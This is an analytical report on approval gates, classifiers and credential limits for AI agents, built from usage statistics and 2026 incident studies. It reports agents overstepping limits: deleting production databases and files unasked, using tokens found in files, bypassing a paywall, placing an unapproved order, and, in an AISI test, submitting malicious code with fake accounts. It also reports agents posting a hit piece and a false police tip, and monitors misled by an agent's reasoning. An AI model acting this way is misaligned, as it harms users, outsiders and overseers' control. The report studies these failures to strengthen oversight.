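Approval rates are high mainly because agents seldom ask to do anything harmful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the rate alone can't show that. If one prompt in 200 concerned a harmful action, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.5% of prompts. In OpenAI's example, Codex's Auto-review, which doesn't get tired, approved 99% of the requests it received.

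Which 3% of prompts people refuse matters more. Suppose users catch dangerous commands at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's paid testers, and one prompt in 200 is dangerous. Then only about one refusal in 44 would stop a dangerous command, and the rest would block harmless actions that the user didn't want.

In May 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at roughly 93%, so refusals seem to have more than halved by August. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may propose fewer bad commands. Allow rules should have lowered the approval rate, since they remove routine approvals from the count. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and it may have measured the two figures differently.

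Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than prompts. A plan describes how the agent intends to do a whole job, and rejecting it is the normal way to change the design. The shop's programmer might reject a safe plan because it fixes the double charge in the wrong part of the code. To test whether users pay more attention to plans, someone would have to plant the same dangerous step in plans and in prompts and compare how often users stopped it.

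Programmers also supervise agents by judging the results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, early adopters who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Correcting an agent afterwards works well for a file edit but badly for an email that has already been sent.

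Experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. However, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply corrections or missing context (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is a dangerous action, so the interruptions are poor evidence that experienced users catch harmful actions.

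### Rules that switch prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed every command for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any code it receives, including code that deletes or uploads files, so the second kind of rule permits almost as much as the first. If both figures are shares of all users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had made it very broad.

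The security company UpGuard (2026) found broad rules less often in 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python command and 2.6% allowed a shell that could run anything. UpGuard counted files, each covering one project, whereas Anthropic counted people, so someone with a broad rule in one project out of ten counts fully in Anthropic's figure. UpGuard's data are also older and come from people who published a file that programmers normally keep private.

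The files show which types of action people had exempted from approval. In 22.2%, the agent could use the standard deletion command on any file, in 19.7% it could push code, and in 21.3% it could contact any web address with a common download tool. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule. Claude Code offers to save an allow rule when a user keeps approving similar commands, so some of these people may have wanted to dismiss a prompt without having decided that deletion was safe.

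Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. Some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines, where the bypass mode is meant to be used, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of trouble with files. Users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

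Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

This is evidence against asking people for approval too often, but it is weaker evidence against requiring approval for only a few types of action. Under Claude Code's old default, users were asked to approve test runs as well as deletions, and a single broad rule could remove both prompts. A user who saw only the deletion prompt would have had less reason to write that rule.

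### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 comes closer to measuring harm. Harm counted as serious if a model graded it 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

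Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. But users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only accounts whose users had agreed to share their data.

Flagging alone could also produce the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and that ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, plus 149 harmless ones in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

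A manually approved session may also include actions that the user never saw. If the user had an allow rule for Python, a harmful script could run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules and sends the script to the classifier. Part of the gap may therefore come from permissive settings rather than careless approvals.

Models are also unreliable judges of severity. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model's severity ratings matched an agreed set of human labels in 64% of cases, though the two human experts had agreed with each other in only 71%. Random rating errors would tend to shrink a real difference between the modes, so they don't easily explain the gap, but a consistent bias in grading one mode could.

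### How often a narrow gate would interrupt

The February study gives a rough idea of how many approval prompts people would see if they had to approve only irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface, through which thousands of companies run their agents. A Claude model read each call with its instructions and conversation history, then estimated how risky the call was, whether anyone could reverse it, and what safeguards applied.

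The model classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats the last two figures as upper limits on human oversight because its checks showed that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without approving the call.

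A gate on irreversible actions would stop 0.8% of calls, while 7.2% of actions reached the edge of the sandbox in OpenAI's internal example. Sandboxes also reduce approval prompts, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's cut them by 84%. But a sandbox still stops harmless web requests that a gate on irreversible actions would let through.

The gate would have to recognize those eight calls, though. If it wrongly stopped 2% of the other 992, the reviewer would get about 20 more prompts, and most of the prompts would then be for reversible actions. The gate would also miss dangerous actions that can be reversed, such as giving an agent access to payouts.

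The 0.8% figure is an average across very different jobs. Nearly half the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before doing anything permanent. In the kettle complaint, two of the six steps, the refund and the reply, are hard or impossible to undo. If the shop handles a hundred complaints a day, the average rate would produce about five prompts for its 600 actions, but a gate on those two steps would produce 200. A narrow gate therefore suits a coding agent better than a support agent, unless a fixed rule or a classifier handles most of the refunds and replies.

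Anthropic also judged each call alone, so the study can't measure how often a series of reversible steps adds up to permanent harm. Anthropic couldn't tell whether some calls were tests or whether the financial trades it saw ever took place.

### Errors inside Anthropic

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour and has published three incidents from it, along with several adapted examples. When it made auto mode the default, it also described three actions the classifier had stopped inside the company. The table sorts them by action type.

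| Action type | Logged errors and adapted examples | Actions auto mode stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or shutdown | Deleted branches in a remote repository after misreading an instruction; tried to cancel a job the user hadn't identified | Tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors |
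| Access and credentials | Uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster; searched for other tokens after a login failed | Chose a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing |
| Sending data outside | Tried to share a script through an outside service | Tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed |
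| Changes to live systems | Attempted to restructure a live database; retried a deployment with its safety check turned off | None described |
| Payments and messages to people | None described | None described |

Most of these actions belong to types on the published lists of critical actions, so an approval gate based on action type could have stopped them for review. The reviewer would still have needed to notice details such as the name of the role in a routine-looking request to grant billing access. A credential that couldn't grant administrative roles would have prevented that mistake without relying on a reviewer.

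The last row is probably empty because of the work Anthropic's engineers do, and it isn't evidence that agents handle money safely. Anthropic also chose which successes to publish and doesn't say how many harmful actions auto mode missed in the same period.

Counts of blocked actions don't fill that gap. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a team at Gusto, a business software company, reports that about 10% of its session transcripts included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the classifier's measured false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 reviewed actions would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial, so the Gusto figure doesn't show whether most of the denials were correct.

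Most trouble with coding agents is less dramatic. Tang and colleagues found 16,118 cases in 20,574 sessions where a user objected to what an agent had done, and 90.5% of these took extra effort from the user or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. (More than a quarter of the sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap.) The agent broke an explicit instruction in 38% of cases and went beyond the task in 10%. Gates on critical actions would not prevent most of these problems, but users can usually repair them. The study includes only harm that someone complained about in the chat, so it would leave out a deletion that nobody noticed.

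### What people want to approve

What programmers say they want fits checks by action type fairly well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 107 others that asked about permissions. Of those surveyed, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. For deletion, 69.2% were less willing, and 23.4% would never allow it. More than half would never give an agent full administrative rights on their machine, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information.

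Programmers cared about where the agent was running as well as what it wanted to do. In an isolated environment, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission, so restricting the whole agent makes people comfortable with fewer approval checks. Several interviewees also complained that agents stayed inside the permitted folder but did more than they were asked to do. After one programmer refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

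Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Even so, a third admitted that they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. These answers support Anthropic's account of approval fatigue better than the 97% figure does, because the users were describing their own attention. They are also a reason not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, as software does when it turns them into an allow rule.

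Some users of auto mode have brought back manual checks for particular actions. In Vorwerck's article, an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks code reviews that Claude writes for colleagues. A cloud engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, so their examples don't show how common the practice is. But all three had accepted automatic review for most of their work and still wanted to make the decision themselves if a mistake would affect other people or a live system.

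## Incidents of deletion

The table covers five cases from 2026 in which an agent deleted something its user wanted to keep. For each case, it shows what was deleted, the agent's authority, whether any gate stood before the deletion, and what limited the loss.

| Case | Loss | Agent's authority | Gate before the deletion | What limited the loss | Who vouches for the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
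| Inbox, February | Emails | Access to the mailbox | Only an instruction to wait for approval | The owner stopped the agent | The owner |
| PocketOS, April | A company's live database | A token for a whole hosting account, which the agent found in a file | Only written rules for the model | The host's offsite backups | The company's founder and the host |
| Web project, July | All 22 tables of a live database | A direct connection to the database and freedom to run commands | None | Backups and copies elsewhere | One developer |
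| Options software, September | 48,218 working files and the project's Git history | Access to the user's files | Only an instruction to leave the originals alone | Nothing known | One developer, whose post is gone |
| Television edit, October | A finished series | None, according to the broadcaster | Unknown | The raw footage survived | Unnamed sources, whom the broadcaster contradicts |

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

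PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a company that rents out computing and storage. Both sides have published accounts of what happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* comes from the founder of PocketOS, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* comes from Railway. Together they give this sequence:

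1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the rehearsal copy of the system.
2. It ran into a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
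4. It sent Railway's programming interface (API) a single request to delete the volume. Railway accepted the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with every recent backup that PocketOS could see.

News reports differ on whether PocketOS had given the agent access to production. According to both first-hand accounts, the agent found the token by itself. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and didn't know it could also delete storage.

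Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that customers can't limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and says this one covered the whole account partly because Railway hadn't made the right choice obvious. Railway is the better authority on what it offered, so the token was broader than it had to be.

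But a narrower token might not have saved the database. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act. He mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through a user's Railway login. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token for managing them had to cover production, so it could presumably have deleted the production volume too. Crane needed a token limited by operation, like the Stripe keys that set access separately for each resource. The agent's request would have failed if its token had no access to volumes.

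Crane at first thought the backups were lost, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether recovery was possible.

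In a post of April 27, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, but PocketOS could hardly have counted on them. In the support thread *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a Railway employee told another customer that the company kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes, apart from a 48-hour grace period after a deletion.

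Before the incident, that 48-hour grace period applied only when a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website. If a program sent the same request through the API, which an agent was more likely to use, Railway erased the volume immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both routes.

A gate in Cursor might not have caught the request. The agent sent it with `curl`, a general tool for contacting web addresses, so a rule about the usual deletion commands would have missed it. A classifier would have been more likely to catch it, since the request contained the word `volumeDelete`. Crane doesn't mention a permission prompt. If one had appeared, a programmer would have understood that the agent wanted to delete a volume, but only an identifier beginning "3d2c42fb" indicated which one. Someone who assumed that an agent working in staging would delete only staging data could have approved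 the request.

A better prompt would have named the environment and the service that was using the volume. Crane wants hosts to go further and make the customer type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type the name itself, so approval by text or email would be the stronger check, provided the agent can't read those messages.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken every principle it was supposed to follow. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause.

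### When the deletion happens inside the database

Railway's 48-hour delay covers only requests that reach Railway's own systems. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad described a command run inside the customer's database that had destroyed the tables holding bookings, customer records and accounts. It is unclear from the thread whether a person or an agent ran it. The customer asked for the same data recovery that PocketOS had received. The accepted answer was that Railway couldn't help without backups the customer had made. The volume was intact, and the database had carried out a valid command.

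An agent did similar damage in July 2026, according to a developer's Reddit post, which is the only evidence for the case. Antipov (2026) retells the post for the Russian site SecurityLab in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database. The agent had permission to explore the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

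The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a record of each change to a database's structure. One Prisma command, `prisma migrate diff`, compares two versions of that structure and can use a "shadow" database to do so, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds from the recorded changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an out-of-date record. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools were lost. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old record didn't include them.

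A gate that checked for deletion commands would probably have missed this one, because its name suggests a harmless comparison. Antipov recommends confirmation before any `prisma migrate` command, which would have caught it. But the developer would then have seen a request to compare two structures, with a database address at the end. To know to refuse it, they would have had to recognize the address as the live database's and know what Prisma does to a shadow database. Many people who use such tools every week would approve the request.

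A read-only credential for the live database would have been more reliable, because the database would have blocked any command to empty its tables, whatever the command's name. The agent could have made the requested changes in a test copy, and the developer could then have applied them to the live site. As it was, backups and data from other sources restored most of the content, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site.

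### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

The fullest account of the September loss is InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), which retells a TechRadar article about another Reddit post. The Reddit user has since deleted the post, so this case also depends on one person's account.

The developer was working on software that analyses past prices of stock options. They asked Claude Code to copy certain files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. It finished ten repair jobs without trouble. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test area, which the developer called the mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows links, which look like folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's working files.

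During the clean-up, the agent didn't recognize the links and followed them. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French site Developpez.com, traces the error to a clean-up script the agent had written itself. The script deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were live. It also destroyed the stored contents in the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, all this took 103 seconds.

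At that speed, the script finishes before anyone has read its output, so watching the agent and stepping in, as many experienced Claude Code users do, offers no protection.

A gate on deletion might have asked for approval if it had recognized what the script did. But if the prompt had asked whether to clear out the old mirror, the developer would have been right to say yes, because they had asked for the mirror to be rebuilt. The prompt would have needed to show where the links led, which was information the agent itself didn't have. A dry run, which counts the files a command would delete without deleting them, could have provided a warning, since someone who expects to lose 7,300 files has good reason to stop if the count is 55,550.

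Read-only access to the originals would have protected them better than any prompt, because the operating system would have blocked the deletion however the script reached the files. A copy of the repository on another machine would have limited the loss. The local repository gave no protection because the script could reach it too.

In all three cases, the agent seems to have meant to delete or reset something disposable but misidentified what it was acting on. PocketOS's agent mistook a production volume for a staging one, the July agent offered a live database as scratch space, and the September agent treated links to real files as part of a test copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes the same kind of mistake, in which the agent took a home folder for a temporary backup.

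Deletion is harder to gate than it seems, because a person may recognize a deletion and still miss that it has the wrong target, as the classifier that Ji and colleagues tested did. Anthropic's testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, and they would probably have approved an even larger share of commands that looked like routine cleanup.

### The television series that an agent probably didn't delete

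On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. According to a summary of the story in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources blamed the production company for giving the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. They said hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew of no AI involvement.

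The claim spread quickly in English. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) attributed it to the unnamed sources, but readers who saw only the headline could easily miss how thin the evidence was. Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found human error, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

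TV4's finding is better evidence than the anonymous claim, so this case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent unless new evidence emerges. A gate in an agent's software wouldn't have prevented an employee's mistake, but a gate on the server could have, and the employee would probably have understood a prompt that named the finished series. A working backup would have made the mistake trivial whoever made it.

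### Rules for the model and rules in the service

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so much larger that the software had to shorten the conversation, and the shortened version left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. These details come from her own posts.

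This is the clearest case for a gate by action type. Email software has a distinct operation for deleting a message, so a gate on that operation would have been triggered, and anyone can understand a request to approve deleting a few hundred emails from their own inbox. Yue had asked for such a gate, but in an instruction to the model. If the agent software or the email service had enforced the rule, shortening the conversation wouldn't have removed it. A read-only credential would have been even safer, since the agent only needed to read the messages to make suggestions. A separate copy of the mailbox would have let her restore the messages but wouldn't have prevented the scramble.

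After the PocketOS loss, Crane said that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." An instruction can fail even when the agent remembers it. PocketOS's agent could quote its rules afterwards, but one of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive Git commands, which didn't cover a request to Railway. Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* recounts that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database although its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it eleven times in capital letters to make no changes. The September agent had been told to leave the originals alone and was working in a test copy, as the developer wanted, when its script followed the links out of that copy.

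A better memory would have helped Yue's agent, and a more broadly worded rule might have helped at PocketOS. Neither would have saved the 48,218 files, because the agent that deleted them had mistaken them for other files and so couldn't have followed a rule about them.

A rule enforced by the service holds even if the model loses track of an instruction or makes a false assumption. Railway now keeps a volume for 48 hours after a deletion request, whether the request came from an agent, a script or an employee. The delay doesn't block legitimate work or require anyone's attention in advance, so it is less of a burden than a permission prompt. However, it only helps if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. PocketOS's customers noticed the next morning, but a company might not notice that an old archive was missing for months.

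Railway also wants agents to connect through its Model Context Protocol server instead of using tokens saved on disk. The server lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach, and its tokens soon expire. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. The PocketOS agent also didn't need an official connection, because it had found a key in a file. Until a company removes its old keys, an agent that can read them can bypass the server.

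These losses are evidence for restricting what an agent can reach rather than asking a person to approve each deletion. A token limited to specific operations at PocketOS, a read-only connection in the July incident and read-only originals in the September one would each have prevented the loss without a prompt. But deletions that a gate stops, like those inside Anthropic, rarely make the news, so this skewed sample can't establish that prompts seldom work. The incidents still show that a prompt is a poor last defence when it repeats the agent's mistaken description of what it is about to delete.

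Restrictions also have to cover the safeguards. PocketOS's visible backups disappeared with the volume, and the September script destroyed the repository needed to restore the files. A delay or a backup protects data only if the agent's credential can't cancel the delay or delete the backup.

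## Incidents involving payments, messages and access

A company can often restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't undo a stranger's reading of a message, and it may have trouble recovering a payment. The same four questions apply to these other types of action: what was lost, what authority the agent had, whether the action had to pass any gate, and what limited the damage.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

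In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered." He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, which it needed for the search. He wanted a price comparison, but Operator placed an order for $31.43, and the eggs were delivered to his home.

OpenAI already had a rule for this type of action. In its launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, it said Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This suggests the agent had to notice that it was about to buy something. A payment service that held the order for Fowler's approval, or a store that required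 a signed payment mandate, would not have depended on the agent noticing.

With Fowler's logins, the agent could buy as well as search. The loss was small only because eggs are cheap. If he had asked for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, the same failure could have cost him a thousand dollars.

OpenAI has since trained its later agent in ChatGPT to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP, and the GPT-5.6 models had near-perfect scores for confirming purchases. So the egg order shows how a confirmation step can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens now.

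### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post, quoted by 404 Media, named Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping".

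At first nobody knew whether a person had ordered the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh considered both possibilities and thought the danger was much the same either way, since one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced in the same article, the operator says they told the agent to blog often and usually answered its reports of comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared, but they left the agent running for six more days. These details come from the operator, who has a reason to play down their own part.

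The blog post would have triggered a gate on publishing because it was addressed to outsiders, but the gate probably wouldn't have helped. The agent was already bringing comments to its operator, who told it to stop asking. Most of its work also consisted of code proposals, comments and blog posts, so a gate on outside messages would have required approval for almost every action. A classifier that held back only posts attacking a named person would have interrupted less and wouldn't have depended on the operator's patience.

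A sandbox designed to protect an agent's owner can leave other people exposed. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the operator had deliberately left the agent free to publish.

Taking the post down would not have undone its effect. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had invented and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article.

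### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented small tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page didn't contain one.

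The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), that they "did not rule out form submissions". The list of dangerous action types was sensible, but it omitted the type involved in this incident. Adding form submissions would also have covered harmless uses, such as searching for a train or choosing a delivery date. A person would have had to approve many of these, or a classifier would have had to distinguish them from submissions such as a murder tip.

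Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. Restricting the whole agent in this way works for tests that can use copies of web pages, but it would make a shop's support agent useless.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A reviewer who sampled the agent's submissions each day might have found the tip much sooner, though still after police had received it.

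### Malicious code and fake accounts

The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

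In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then used fake accounts to vouch for the code and press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public had also opened some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

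Faulty test instructions partly explain the incident. In some runs, including this one, they wrongly ruled out the intended solution, making the task nearly impossible. But agents also went beyond what they were allowed to do in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

The agent opened accounts, submitted code and sent messages, so a gate on contacting outsiders should have fired several times. Whether it would have depends on where AISI had put it. A gate on an email tool would miss a message sent through a web page or a shell command. Allowing or blocking whole websites would also have worked poorly, because an agent may need to download a tool from the same site where it could submit malicious code. The gate would have had to let the agent read from the site while stopping it from signing up or posting.

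Limits on the whole agent would have been simpler. With the internet off, none of these messages could have left the test. The run did have one such limit, a budget for the amount of text the model could process. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the run ended only when the agent used up this budget, while it was still pressing the maintainers. AISI now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. According to Anthropic, AISI has also committed to running such tests offline until it has stronger controls.

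### What the model said when asked

Some gates rely on the agent to recognize a dangerous step and stop. AISI and Anthropic tested that kind of judgment by replaying the incident in simulation, where the model could not reach real people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted its code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue from there or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

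With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every replay, even with 16 added facts. Explicitly prohibiting the attack worked much better than adding evidence of harm. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays (12%). Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

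Replays by Anthropic and AISI together suggest that a warning works best before an agent has committed to a plan. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% when Anthropic inserted a warning about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic made clear that the model was dealing with real developers. AISI's less encouraging results are consistent with this, because its replays began when the model was already about to submit the code.

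The replays are strong evidence against relying on Mythos 5 to stop itself during a long, difficult task. They give some support to a separate classifier gate, since the model recognized the harm more often when asked about it directly. But a classifier would need the relevant facts, because without the added facts Mythos 5 usually failed to answer correctly even when asked.

A classifier may also repeat the agent's errors if it relies on the agent's account. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues write that such reasoning would probably have misled one of Anthropic's monitors in a similar incident. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's reasoning from Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic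 says the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have flagged the AISI behaviour immediately, but these safeguards were off during the test.

The problem affects more than one model. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. Anthropic's newer models did so in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the lower rates may overstate their improvement. Astra's rate is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fake.

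### Access that nobody had granted

In October 2026, Curi and Isenstadt reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude had obtained vote totals from a state website during an internal Anthropic project meant to collect public data for statistics. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), that the model requested an access token "without being asked to" and used it to query data that normally cost a fee. An old version of the website issued these tokens to visitors.

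Georgia officials dispute part of this account. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), the secretary of state's office said the information was available on its free public Data Hub. If so, the state may have lost nothing, and "bypassed a paywall" makes the event sound worse than it was. Anthropic's admission still stands, because the model obtained a token nobody had given it for the task. The model did not reach the voter registration system or any individual voter's records.

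A gate on access changes could easily have missed this. Adding an account to a group of administrators is an operation that software can recognize, but requesting a token from a website can look like loading a page. The agent at PocketOS found a key in a file and used it without requesting access. Even if Claude had asked for approval, a prompt showing only the token request would not have included the fee, so the person would have needed to know the website's terms.

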